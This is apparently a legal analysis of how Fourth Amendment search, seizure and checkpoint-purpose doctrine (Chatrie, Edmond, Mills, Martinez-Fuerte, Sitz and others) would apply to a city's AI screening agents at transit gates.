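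After the holding, the appeals court still had to decide whether the warrant rested on probable cause and described each step precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would already have held the later steps invalid. She noted that the officers first wanted the additional data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The justices also left open whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), prosecutors probably can, so Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing. Since July 2025, Google has kept this data on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

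For automated agents, the records an agency keeps matter most. A gate that checks a rider without storing any data leaves no record to examine, but a network of gates that recognizes a million riders a day and stores the times and stations creates something closer to Google's database. The city could answer that its records cover only public places and fixed points. Kagan herself distinguished an older case about a radio beeper in a car partly because the police had followed the car only on public roads.

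### License plates and phones after *Chatrie*

Courts are now having that argument about license-plate readers. In January 2026, before *Chatrie*, a federal court in Virginia held that Norfolk's citywide camera program was not a search. *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (Parsi, 2026) criticizes that decision. The disagreement continued after *Chatrie*. In September, a federal district court again found that using Flock's cameras was not a search (*Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"*, Reason, 2026).

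Then, in *Kyle*, a federal court in Oklahoma held that police had violated a woman's rights by searching plate data without a warrant. R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) counts it as the country's first such ruling against a Flock search. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, describe it as a break with the previous consensus and expect later cases to depend on the features of each system. But Nishar and Crocker (2026) report in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that within days a California trial court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's searches of its plate data. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented the plaintiffs.

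By November, Tokson (2026) saw recent federal and state decisions as a sign that Flock cameras are unconstitutional (*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*). That was too confident. In December, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Cook County drivers in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* (2026), holding that Illinois's use of plate readers, as they had described it, was not an unconstitutional search. According to the drivers, the system made more than 141 million detections in a single month. But the complaint did not allege that the cameras captured anything except plates. State law also restricts the police to listed uses, such as investigating carjackings and other violent crimes, and the police delete the images after 90 days. According to Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, the Sixth Circuit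 has a similar question before it in *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which police tracked a suspect by his plate without a warrant.

The government has much more power over phones at the border. The First Circuit held in *Alasaad v. Mayorkas* (2021) that border officers need neither a warrant nor probable cause to search one. In September 2025 agents at Boston's airport took the phone of Andrew Lattarulo, an immigration lawyer known for online videos about immigrants' rights, copied everything on it and sent it back eight days later. *Federal Judge in Boston Rules Against Warrantless Airport Search of Lawyer's Cellphone* (Turley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed him to pursue his claim. Despite the headline, the reasoning Turley quotes is about free speech. The judge saw signs that the agents were retaliating against Lattarulo for his public statements. The ruling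 therefore offers little protection to a traveller whose phone an automated system picks by a neutral rule.

### Data that only a machine reads

The government has Lattarulo's data in a form that nobody can yet read, and wants the judge's permission to convert and search it. An automated agent often leaves data in a similar state, since it may analyse a million faces or conversations and show officials only a few. The law is unsettled on whether the agent has searched the rest, and this question matters a great deal for mass screening.

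The case against counting automated screening as a search or seizure is that privacy means privacy from other people. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer searches, argues that under the Supreme Court's decisions, an intrusion occurs when a human observes something. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance reasoned similarly in 2023, when it approved rules letting the National Security Agency's software label and organize intercepted messages without treating each operation as a query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a student note in the Texas Law Review, the judges thought the sorted data stayed inert until someone retrieved or used it. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes messages on arrival but returns results only when an analyst asks for them.

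These rulings concerned a surveillance statute and whether the procedures were reasonable, so they do not establish that software cannot search. Their exemption also does not cover software that presents information to a person, or that makes affirmative use of it with no person involved. The judges gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list by itself. The student note tries to preserve the human-centred view by asking whether the system produces anything observable, and a no-fly listing meets that test.

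By either standard, the system uses a rider's data when it keeps the gate shut. It is harder to say whether it also searches the riders it lets through. If only flagged riders count as searched, the city can say that it searched 1,000 riders instead of a million, and that the flag supplied the suspicion for each search. The screening would then no longer count as suspicionless, although the sensors would still examine every rider. The metal-detector ruling is a good reason to resist this view. That machine also examined everyone and sounded for only a few, and the court still treated walking through it as a search.

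*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (Ferguson, 2025) challenges the human-centred view on technical grounds. Ferguson argues that object-recognition software actively searches video whether or not anyone looks, unlike an officer glancing at a screen. The software picks out every object in the frame and matches each one against patterns learned from earlier images, so that police can later find, for example, every man carrying an umbrella. His account of the technology is right, but it does not quite settle the legal question, since a drug dog also actively looks for something and its sniff is not always a search.

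Both sides can find some support in *Chatrie*. Kagan's opinion says the search occurred when police gained access to the location data, which fits the idea that human access matters. Gorsuch also found a search earlier, when the government compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data at the first step.

### When a private operator acts for the government

Companies build most of these systems and run some of them, so the law on private searches is relevant. *Jacobsen*, the case of the damaged parcel, also sets the basic rule for those searches. The Fourth Amendment did not prevent the freight company's employees from opening the box, and the agent who arrived later could look at what they had already found. He needed his own justification to go further.

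A private company's search counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's instrument or agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests after certain safety violations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, though the government had not directly ordered them. The government had overridden conflicting state laws and union contracts, made clear that it wanted the tests and access to the results, and barred workers from their jobs for a time if they refused.

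*Skinner* would easily cover a contractor that runs the city's transit gates on the city's instructions. It would also cover CLEAR's part in the first electronic gates at Atlanta, where TSA decided who could pass. It might not cover a company that screens customers for its own reasons but regularly passes the results to the police. Lower courts usually ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own purposes.

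*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied these rules to software. AOL's filter stopped an email because the digital fingerprint of one of its four attachments matched a known image of child sexual abuse. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the center was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, because federal law gave it special duties and powers. The analyst also went further than AOL, whose software matched one file without opening the email or its attachments.

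When a company's software matches a file that no employee has looked at, courts disagree about whether the company has already searched it, which would let police open it without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit said yes in *United States v. Miller* (2020), because a match made it virtually certain what the file showed. The Ninth Circuit said no in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), because an officer who looks at the image learns more than the match revealed. Most screening software gives far less certain results than a fingerprint match, so even *Miller* gives officers little support for treating an AI system's guess as though a person had already looked at the file.

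In *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines*, law professor David Gray (2024) would drop the requirement of government action, at least in its present form. He notes that the Fourth Amendment protects "the people" and does not mention officials. When the states ratified it, American cities had no professional police, and private citizens made arrests and carried out searches under warrants. The writs of assistance that James Otis attacked were open to "all officers and Subjects", and Otis complained that even customs officers' servants could lord it over householders. Gray concludes that the founders feared arbitrary searches by anyone who threatened the security of the people as a whole. Today, he argues, that includes technology companies and their robots, some of which affect people's lives more than government bodies do.

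Gray pairs this with an argument about who may sue. Under the current rule, people can complain only of violations of their own privacy. In the 1970s, tax agents hired private investigators to take a Bahamian banker's briefcase while he was out at dinner, and copied the documents in it. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), the Supreme Court applied this rule and let prosecutors use the documents against one of the bank's customers, because the briefcase did not belong to the customer. Gray would let any competent person ask a court to stop an unlawful program, but would reserve compensation for people it had directly harmed. This proposal does not depend on the one about private companies, and it would matter more for government screening, where each person's injury is small.

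The history supports Gray's argument less than he suggests. Otis attacked a power that the Crown had given to private people, and the agency rule already covers such searches. Gray concedes that many of the searchers in the founding cases were officials or acted for them. A shop's robot that nobody in government asked for is different, and treating it as a state actor would also subject every store detective to the Constitution. Since 1921 the Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not cover private searches.

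His best modern evidence is a sentence in *Carpenter* that called the location records "the product of a search". He reads this as a hint that the phone company searched when it gathered them. In *Chatrie*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the police conduct the search, and do so when they acquire the data.

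## The purpose of the screening program

If stopping a rider at a closed gate is a seizure, or scanning her with its sensors is a search, the city must justify screening people it does not suspect, starting with the program's purpose. It cannot justify the screening if the main purpose is to catch criminals, however brief and polite each stop is.

### The narcotics checkpoints in Indianapolis

In August 1998 the Indianapolis police began stopping cars to find drugs. By November they had run six roadblocks, each with about 30 officers, at places chosen weeks ahead based on crime statistics and traffic flow. They stopped a set number of cars at a time and let other traffic pass until they had finished with those. An officer told each driver that this was a drug checkpoint, asked for a license and registration, looked for signs of impairment and examined the car from outside. A drug dog walked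 around it. Officers could not stop cars out of turn, and they could search one only with consent or individualized suspicion. The average stop lasted two to three minutes.

The police stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, 55 for drug crimes and 49 for other offences. The Supreme Court put the hit rate, or arrests per vehicle stopped, at about nine percent. For drug crimes alone, it was under five percent.

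Two of the drivers, James Edmond and Joell Palmer, sued on behalf of everyone the police had stopped or might stop. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Court had never approved a checkpoint whose primary purpose was to detect ordinary crime. The checkpoints it had upheld served either border control, by looking for illegal immigrants near the border, or road safety, by looking for drunk drivers.

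The city pointed out that those checkpoints also led to arrests. O'Connor agreed that they were law enforcement, but replied that if a purpose could be described this broadly, the police could justify a roadblock for almost anything. The city also stressed the harm that drugs do. She accepted this, but answered that the seriousness of a threat does not determine which methods the police may use against it. Finally, the city argued that officers cannot tell from passing traffic which cars carry drugs. The same is true whenever someone hides something illegal in a car, so the argument has no limit. A city defending an AI agent at its transit gates would probably repeat the last two arguments, and they would be no stronger there.

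### Exceptions and dissents

O'Connor's opinion did not restrict border searches or searches at airports and government buildings, where the need to protect the public can be especially acute. Police may still run sobriety checkpoints and act on what they properly learn at a lawful one, so an officer looking for drunk drivers can arrest someone with cocaine on the passenger seat. In an emergency, police may also set up a roadblock that would otherwise be barred as crime control, such as one to stop an imminent terrorist attack or catch a dangerous fugitive who is likely to take a particular road.

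Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He would have judged the checkpoints by what officers did there, which was to check licenses and look for drunk drivers. The Court had already treated both aims as legitimate, and the 49 arrests for other offences showed that these aims were real. Nothing suggested that the dog lengthened the stops, and in his view it did not matter that the city also hoped to find drugs. Justice Clarence Thomas joined him, but doubted that the framers would have called any program of indiscriminate stops reasonable. He applied the Court's earlier checkpoint cases because nobody had asked it to overrule them.

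According to *Suspicionless Witness Stops* (Gentithes, 2020), the legal scholar Barry Friedman would also have upheld the checkpoints because supervisors approved them in advance, officers chose cars neutrally, and every driver got the same brief treatment. That is a sensible test for human police, who find it hard to treat everyone alike, but software can do so easily. An agent that put the same questions to a million riders could meet Friedman's conditions whatever it was looking for, including unpaid fines. If courts dropped the purpose test, automation would therefore remove much of the remaining protection.

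### Asking for witnesses

Police may sometimes stop everyone to help solve a crime if they are not looking for the criminal among the people they stop. *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004) arose after an unknown driver killed a 70-year-old cyclist in Lombard, Illinois, just after midnight on a Saturday. About a week later, at the same place and hour, police stopped each car for 10 to 15 seconds, asked whether the occupants had seen anything the previous weekend, and gave the driver a flyer. Robert Lidster's minivan swerved and nearly hit an officer, who then smelled alcohol on Lidster's breath. Lidster challenged his drunk-driving conviction, and the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that the stop was unconstitutional under *Edmond*.

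All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that reading of *Edmond*. The Indianapolis police wanted to know whether drivers were committing crimes, whereas the Lombard police wanted drivers' help with a crime probably committed by someone else. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that suspicion has little role in such a stop, and that the questions are less likely to frighten or incriminate anyone. The officers' conduct was consistent with this reasoning. According to the Department of Justice's *Illinois v. Lidster* (2003), a brief supporting Illinois, the officer handing out flyers did not ask for names, licenses or proof of insurance, and did not ticket people for unfastened seat belts.

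Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two others, agreed that *Edmond* did not decide the case, but would have let the Illinois courts do the balancing. Unlike pedestrians, who can keep walking, drivers must stop at a roadblock, and some would find an unannounced one at midnight alarming. The police hoped to meet workers going home from a late shift, but nothing in the record showed that they had checked when shifts ended, or that a roadblock would work better than flyers on the workers' parked cars.

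Lower courts have since disagreed about whether police may stop one person, rather than everyone, because he might be a witness. Gentithes collects the cases. Nebraska's highest court allowed such a stop in 2016. The officer had stopped a driver who might have seen another man driving drunk, and the driver turned out to be drunk himself. Maine's highest court rejected one in 2012, when an officer who had found a crashed car stopped a driver four miles away, ninety minutes later. An Illinois appeals court approved the stop of a teenager whom police took for a homicide witness. Gentithes, who represented the teenager, argues that *Lidster* rested on stopping everyone alike, and that without this condition officers can use witness stops to single out young men of colour.

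His argument is stronger, and the issue would matter more with automated agents. If transit gates recorded journeys, then after a shooting the agent could find the forty riders who had passed through the station at the time and hold each of them for questions on their next trip. *Lidster* would support questioning everyone at that station for a few seconds a week later, but it gives much less support to closing a gate on forty people whom a computer has selected.

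### Evidence for the police

A screening program can fail even when it is meant to help people. In 1989 the public hospital of the Medical University of South Carolina, in Charleston, began testing the urine of maternity patients whom staff suspected of using cocaine. It referred those who tested positive to counselling, but cocaine use did not appear to fall. A nurse then heard on the news that police in Greenville were arresting pregnant users, and the hospital offered to help the local prosecutor do the same. A task force of hospital staff, police and officials wrote a policy that used the threat of arrest to push women into treatment. At first, police arrested women who tested positive during labour without offering them treatment. Ten women later sued over the policy.

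In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the defendants argued that the program served a special need beyond ordinary law enforcement, namely protecting mothers and children. The Supreme Court accepted that this may have been the ultimate goal, but held that the immediate objective was to produce evidence for the police. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that law enforcement always serves some broader social aim, so a test that looked only at ultimate goals would excuse almost any search. He distinguished the program from cases in which doctors come across evidence of a crime during ordinary treatment and must by law report it. The Court assumed that the women had not consented and sent the question of consent back to the appeals court.

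The line between immediate and ultimate aims is less clear than it sounds. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, objected that nearly every search aims immediately at evidence of some kind, and that the Court had looked to the ultimate goal, such as safe railways, in all its earlier drug-testing cases. He rejected the Charleston policy because police and prosecutors were involved in it from the start. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that passing test results to the police was not a search.

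Kennedy's approach is easier to apply to automated screening, because a judge can find out who designed an agent and who receives its alerts without ranking the city's goals.

### How courts find a purpose

When officers suspect a particular person, their motives hardly matter under the Fourth Amendment. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in a Washington, D.C., drug area saw a truck wait unusually long at a stop sign, turn without signalling and speed off. They stopped it, supposedly to give a warning, and saw one of the men inside holding crack cocaine. The defendants argued that traffic rules are so numerous that police can always find an excuse to stop someone. A unanimous Court held that the traffic violations justified the stop, whatever the officers' real motives. It added that challenges to race-based enforcement belong under the Equal Protection Clause, not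 the Fourth Amendment.

In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to an alleged policy. In 2003, FBI agents arrested Abdullah al-Kidd, an American citizen, as he checked in for a flight. They had a warrant to hold him as a witness whose testimony prosecutors might otherwise lose. He spent 16 days in custody, and prosecutors never called him to testify. He alleged that Attorney General John Ashcroft had authorized such warrants as a pretext for holding terrorism suspects. The Court held that this motive would not make the arrest unlawful, because the warrant rested on facts about al-Kidd himself. It said that, outside special-needs and administrative searches, purpose matters only when the government searches or seizes people under a general scheme without individualized suspicion.

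The city has another reason to argue that an alert supplies the suspicion for each search, because under *al-Kidd* a court could not then consider the program's purpose. That argument fails if the scan before the alert is itself a search, as the metal-detector ruling suggests.

Judges determine the purpose of a suspicionless program from documents and conduct. Indianapolis had conceded its purpose. Charleston's policy covered the chain of custody for urine samples, the criminal charges for each stage of pregnancy and arrest procedures. It made no change to medical care apart from addiction treatment. Police decided who received the test results and regularly attended the treatment team's meetings.

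In *Mills v. District of Columbia* (2009), the D.C. Circuit considered a checkpoint program whose purpose officials had worded more carefully. After a triple homicide in Washington's Trinidad neighbourhood in May 2008, police set up eleven checkpoints around part of it over five days in June. They stopped every car going in and asked the driver for a reason. They accepted six reasons, including living or working there, visiting relatives and attending a verified community event. Anyone could walk in without being questioned. The police stopped 951 vehicles, turned away 48 and made one arrest, for driving with an open container of alcohol. The people they turned away included Caneisha Mills, who would not say who she was or what she planned to do, and a woman who would not give details of a political meeting.

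The original order listed preventing and deterring crime among its aims. After Mills and others sued, the District rewrote it to say that the primary purpose was to protect people by discouraging violent drivers from coming in, not to make arrests or find evidence of ordinary crime. The D.C. Circuit held that deterring crime is crime control just as much as detecting it, because otherwise police could stop anyone without suspicion as long as they were not looking for evidence. The court ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to win and had met the requirements for a preliminary injunction. DCist's *neighborhood safety zones* reports that seven of eight judges later voted against rehearing the case. *PCJF Updates*, published by the Partnership for Civil Justice, whose lawyers brought the suit, reports that the police chief then rescinded the program.

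Narrowing the program's target does not help either. A New York appeals court threw out a drug conviction that arose from a stop at a checkpoint against car theft, because controlling car theft is also general crime control, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Checkpoint Vehicle Stop Illegal* (2013).

A program's results are also evidence of its purpose. Border Patrol checkpoints inside the country are lawful if they are mainly for immigration control, but many of them also find drugs. In *US v. Summers*, a federal court in California had three years of figures for one such checkpoint, where agents had apprehended about 1,746 people, 1,579 of them over immigration and 167 over drugs. The judge accepted that the checkpoint's purpose was immigration control.

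Defendants can demand such figures. In *United States v. Soto-Zuniga* (2016), a man whose car was found to contain methamphetamine at the San Clemente checkpoint asked for the checkpoint's arrest and search statistics, and the trial judge refused. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the refusal was an abuse of discretion, vacated the conviction and ordered a hearing on the checkpoint's primary purpose, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Hector Soto-Zuniga*.

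### Programs with more than one purpose

A city cannot make a drug checkpoint lawful by adding a license check, because the same step would then justify a checkpoint for any purpose. In *Edmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether police running a genuine license or sobriety checkpoint may look for drugs as a secondary aim, but it pointed to an older principle that a search should stay reasonably related to its original justification.

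The D.C. Circuit has looked to a roadblock's primary purpose. It upheld a conviction that resulted from a roadblock stop when the trial judge had found that the primary purpose was traffic regulation, and it sent cases back when the record did not show which purpose was primary.

The Second Circuit gave the police more latitude in *United States v. Bernacet*. One night in October 2010, officers at a two-hour traffic-safety checkpoint in the Bronx ran every driver's license through a police database, according to Midpage's *United States v. Bernacet* (2013). The search showed that Ronnie Bernacet was on parole. It was nearly midnight, and one officer believed that parolees usually had a nine o'clock curfew. The police found a loaded pistol on him. The court treated the database search as a trivial extension of a lawful stop, according to Justia's *United States v. Bernacet* (2013). As with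 extra questions, a limit on added time does little to restrain software, which can check a rider against many databases before the gate opens.

### What an automated agent leaves in writing

Many of the things that steer an automated agent exist as files, and each resembles evidence that judges have already used.

| Part of the agent | Nearest evidence in the cases | What would suggest crime control |
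|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The Indianapolis police chief's directives | An order to report any sign of an offence |
| Alert categories | The list of charges in Charleston's policy | Separate alerts for drugs or arrest warrants |
| Training objective | Arrest figures from Border Patrol checkpoints | Training examples labelled by whom police later arrested |
| Retention rule | Charleston's chain of custody for samples | Storing faces and answers after the rider has passed |
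| Data sharing | Police access to the Charleston nurse's files | Sending every alert to detectives |

These files can contradict each other. A city might instruct its agent to look only for weapons but buy a model trained on arrest records, which flags people who resemble past arrestees. The city could fairly say that flagging them was never its purpose. Its position would weaken if its own logs showed the pattern for months and it changed nothing.

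Some agents also write out their reasoning before they act. In a single encounter, that reasoning resembles an officer's private motive, which courts may not examine under *Edmond*. But the same software runs at every gate, so a pattern in its reasoning across thousands of riders reflects the program as a whole.

Automation makes the purpose test harder to apply. Indianapolis used a dog that detected drugs, and would have needed another dog to look for something else. An AI agent that listens to a rider's answers and watches her on camera can look for weapons, drugs, immigration violations and unpaid fines in the same ten seconds. If the agent has twenty alert categories, none of them may be the primary purpose. A judge could ask whether each category would be lawful on its own. No Supreme Court decision requires this, but it fits the principle that a search should stay related to its justification,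 and it would stop a city from hiding a forbidden aim among acceptable ones.

The agent's purpose can also change overnight. To change the purpose of its drug checkpoints, Indianapolis would have needed new signs, new directives and new briefings for 30 officers. An administrator can add one line to an agent's instructions, and the next day every gate will look for something new while riders notice no difference. A ruling on the original program would not cover the changed one. In *Mills*, the judges could compare the old and new orders because they had both on paper. To do the same for an agent, a court would need every version of its instructions and settings, with dates.

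If the city keeps its recordings from the gates, it can decide years later to search them for people with arrest warrants, without stopping anyone again. *Edmond* concerns the purpose of stops, so riders would have to argue, as Okello Chatrie did, that obtaining the records is itself a search.

### The transit gates, with and without warrant checks

Suppose first that the agent looks only for weapons. It asks each rider whether she is carrying one and whether anyone has given her something to carry, and a guard checks her bag if the agent flags her. The agent does not try to identify her, and it deletes the scan when the gate opens.

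The city would compare the weapons-only gate with screening at airports and government buildings. The riders' lawyers would cite *Mills*, in which the court treated preventing shootings as crime control. The city could reasonably answer that the police in Trinidad were guarding public streets, whereas a gun on a moving train threatens people who cannot get away, in a place the city runs. That is closer to the immediate danger a drunk driver poses. The gate would probably pass the purpose test, though the city would still have to show that the danger is real and the screening reasonable. Its case would weaken if the police helped design the program and prosecuted most of the people it caught, as in Charleston.

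Suppose the agent also checks each rider's face against a list of people with outstanding arrest warrants, which adds no time. The city would rely on *Bernacet* and on the question the Court left open in *Edmond*, and would argue that finding weapons remains the main purpose.

The program's own figures might undermine the claim that its purpose is to find weapons. If one entry in a thousand involved someone with an outstanding warrant, the gates would identify such people about 1,000 times a day, but they might find only a handful of guns. A judge who counted results, as in *Summers*, would conclude that the program is mainly for arresting wanted people. The design would support that conclusion, because only the warrant check requires identifying people. In the Bronx, police at least had a road-safety reason to look at each driver's license.

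Police in Jackson, Mississippi, have tried something close to the second version without software. In January 2022 they began stopping drivers in a program called "Ticket, Arrest, Tow". *Anti-Crime Checkpoints in Jackson, Mississippi, Blatantly Violate the Fourth Amendment* (Sullum, 2022) reports that the chief described the program's purpose as finding "wanted individuals" and counted more than 100 felony arrests within weeks. Officers at the checkpoints told drivers that they were checking licenses and insurance. The Mississippi branch of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to the chief that the program was general crime control, and his own account of it shows that the group was right.

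The emergency exception would help the city only a little. The city could use the gates to look for one dangerous fugitive whom police expect to flee by train that evening, but not to check permanently against every outstanding warrant. O'Connor ruled out that kind of search when she refused to let police stop cars routinely in case a felon happened to be inside.

### Relabelling crime control as safety

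Rehnquist's most lasting objection was that the same checkpoints might have been lawful if Indianapolis had given them another purpose. On this view, a rule that officials can satisfy by restating a program's purpose protects nobody and penalizes officials who are honest about it. Sekhon (2017), in *Purpose, Policing, and the Fourth Amendment*, goes further, finding that the Supreme Court uses three different approaches to purpose (objective, subjective and programmatic) without explaining why, and that none of them makes police behave properly.

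Judges do not have to accept the stated purpose. O'Connor told them to examine all the available evidence, and in *Mills* a rewritten order did not save the program. To make "weapons only" believable, the city would have to give up identifying riders, storing their faces and sending routine alerts to detectives. Riders would be better off with those limits even if officials privately wanted arrests.

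The objection still has force against a careful government. O'Connor accepted that two programs could look the same from outside though only one might be lawful. Indianapolis printed its purpose on road signs, the District rewrote its order during a lawsuit, and Jackson's chief told reporters his aim. A city that took legal advice before writing its first instruction would avoid these mistakes.

Whether the test works against such a city depends on who can see its files. Soto-Zuniga got access to the checkpoint's statistics because the government was prosecuting him. A rider whom the gate delays for a minute would have to sue first, and the company that built the agent might resist disclosure by calling its training data a trade secret.

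## Intrusiveness and effectiveness

A program with a lawful purpose can still be unreasonable if it burdens people too much for what it achieves. Courts make this comparison using the factors from *Brown v. Texas*. The Supreme Court has explained how to measure those factors most fully in two roadside checkpoint cases, one from California and one from Michigan. In both, it weighed the delay and alarm to a single driver against the benefit of the whole program. This method favors a machine that can stop a million people a day, because each extra stop may add to the benefit without increasing the burden on any one person.

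### The checkpoint at San Clemente

The Border Patrol's San Clemente checkpoint was on the main highway from San Diego to Los Angeles, 66 road miles north of the Mexican border. An agent watched the northbound cars as they slowed almost to a halt. He let most of them continue without questioning and sent a few to a side area, where other agents asked about citizenship and immigration status, usually for three to five minutes. Amado Martinez-Fuerte was driving two women who had entered the country on false papers. The government conceded that the agents had no specific reason to send his car aside.

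In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for seven justices that the checkpoint stops were lawful. He distinguished objective intrusion, which is what officers actually do, from subjective intrusion, which is the concern or fright that a stop causes in lawful travellers. The objective intrusion consisted of the stop, the questions and a look at the car from outside. It was no milder than when a patrol car pulls over a driver, for which the Court had required reasonable suspicion a year earlier. Powell thought the checkpoint caused appreciably less subjective intrusion than a patrol stop, because drivers knew or could find out where it was, and its regular operation reassured them that the stops had official approval. The Court's *United States v. Ortiz* (1975), about the same checkpoint, mentions a large black-on-yellow sign about a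 mile before it.

Powell wrote that the main protection for drivers was the limited scope of the stop. Agents could ask a question or two and perhaps ask to see a document, but they needed consent or probable cause to search a car.

The Court's evidence that the checkpoint worked came from eight days in 1974, when about 146,000 vehicles passed through, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. Agents sent 820 of them aside and found 725 people who were in the country illegally, in 171 vehicles. Those 171 were about 0.12% of all vehicles and about a fifth of those sent aside. The Court had no comparable figures for a second checkpoint in the same case, near Sarita, Texas, but upheld it anyway. It also declined to consider whether another policy, such as a ban on knowingly employing illegal immigrants, would work as well, because arguments of that kind could block almost any search.

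Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that checkpoints are a "dragnetlike procedure" that detains thousands of innocent people, more than roving patrols can. Powell considered numbers only when he praised the practice of sending just a few cars aside because it spared most drivers the questions. Brennan replied that the Fourth Amendment starts from no intrusion at all, so sparing some people cannot count in favour of stopping others.

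### Two arrests in Saginaw County

In 1986, Michigan's state police tested a sobriety checkpoint on a road in Saginaw County. For 75 minutes after midnight, nineteen officers stopped every car and looked for signs of intoxication. According to FindLaw's text of *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), 126 vehicles came through, and the average delay was about 25 seconds. Officers took two drivers aside for sobriety tests and arrested one of them. They also arrested a driver who had gone through without stopping.

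Michigan's courts struck down the state's sobriety checkpoint program. They considered the stop itself a slight intrusion but thought it could frighten drivers who did not know they were free to turn off before reaching the checkpoint. After extensive testimony, the trial judge also found that sobriety checkpoints did little to reduce drunk driving.

The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should consider the fear a stop causes in law-abiding drivers, not a drinker's fear of a sobriety checkpoint. He also thought the Michigan judges had examined effectiveness too closely. He read *Brown* as leaving the choice among reasonable police methods to accountable officials, who understand "limited public resources, including a finite number of police officers". The Michigan checkpoint had produced two arrests from 126 vehicles, about 1.6%, and an expert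 had put the usual rate in other states at around 1%. Since the Court had accepted 0.12% at San Clemente, it saw no reason to reject the Michigan program.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because one of the two arrested drivers never stopped for the officers' questions. The sample was also only 126 vehicles, and one fewer arrest would have halved the rate.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, compared the majority to a business that counts its receipts and ignores its expenses. He asked how many drunk drivers the same 19 officers would have caught on ordinary patrol, which nobody had measured. Michigan had modelled its program on Maryland's, which over several years had stopped 41,000 motorists at 125 checkpoints and made 143 arrests, about 0.3%. Michigan's state police had made 71,000 drunk-driving arrests in 1984 without any checkpoints.

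The police commander admitted that the arrest rate was "very low" but argued that the checkpoints deterred people from drinking and driving. Stevens did not object to deterrence, but he pointed out that proving it requires counting the crimes avoided. The record contained one attempt to do this. Alcohol-related accidents fell by 10% in a Maryland county with checkpoints and by 11% in a comparison county without them. Fatal accidents doubled in the first county and fell from 16 to 3 in the second. The fatal accident counts are small enough to vary widely by chance, so they hardly prove that checkpoints cause deaths, but they show no sign of a benefit either.

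Stevens also explained why he could accept the San Clemente checkpoint but not the Saginaw one. A smuggler's car looks like any other, while a drunk driver can usually be spotted by his driving. The San Clemente checkpoint therefore produced thousands of arrests that patrols could not have made. Brennan added that a court may balance interests only when a stop's intrusion is slight, and that the majority had treated the slight intrusion as settling the result.

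The dissenters made the stronger argument about evidence, but the majority's approach is still the law. Under it, a city with an automated screening program needs little more than a serious problem, a reasonable method and some results.

### A danger that is more than a symbol

The Supreme Court has occasionally demanded more. Georgia required candidates for certain state offices to certify that they had passed a urine test for drugs within the 30 days before they qualified for nomination or election. Libertarian Party nominees sued, and in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997) the justices struck the law down, with only Rehnquist dissenting, although they considered the test itself relatively noninvasive. The state could not point to any concrete danger, and it conceded that no fear or suspicion of drug use by its officials had prompted the law. The test was also badly designed, because candidates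 chose the date and anyone who was not hopelessly addicted could stop using drugs for long enough to pass. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the law reduced privacy "for a symbol's sake", as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Bars Drug Tests for Political Candidates* reported.

A government does not have to wait for a disaster before screening people. The Court had earlier approved drug tests for customs employees without proof of a drug problem among them. According to the National Academies digest, courts have also treated a lack of incidents at airports as a possible sign that the screening works. That makes an airport program almost impossible to discredit with evidence, because an attack would also support it by showing the need for screening.

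The city with the transit gates could probably show that guns on trains are a real danger, but the design of its program would be harder to defend. Keeping an ordinary gate beside the questioning gate at each station best supports the argument that screening is voluntary, but anyone with a gun will use the ordinary gate, much as a Georgia candidate could pick a convenient test date. If every gate asks questions, the program may find more guns, but a rider has a stronger claim that the gate seizes her.

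### Notice, escalation and turning back

In airport cases, courts look more closely at how screeners treat people at each step. In *Hartwell*, Judge Alito treated everything from the metal detector to the screener's hand in the passenger's pocket as a single search with a single justification. Every step of the gradual escalation he praised therefore had to serve the aim of keeping weapons off aircraft. He also relied on the public setting, which was odd because the screeners had taken Hartwell to a private area for the last step.

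Notice mattered because it lets people decide whether to travel. Airports had screened passengers since at least 1974, and Alito found it inconceivable that Hartwell did not know he would have to go through screening. Under an older formula, which the Supreme Court has quoted, a passenger should have advance warning so that he can avoid the search by not flying.

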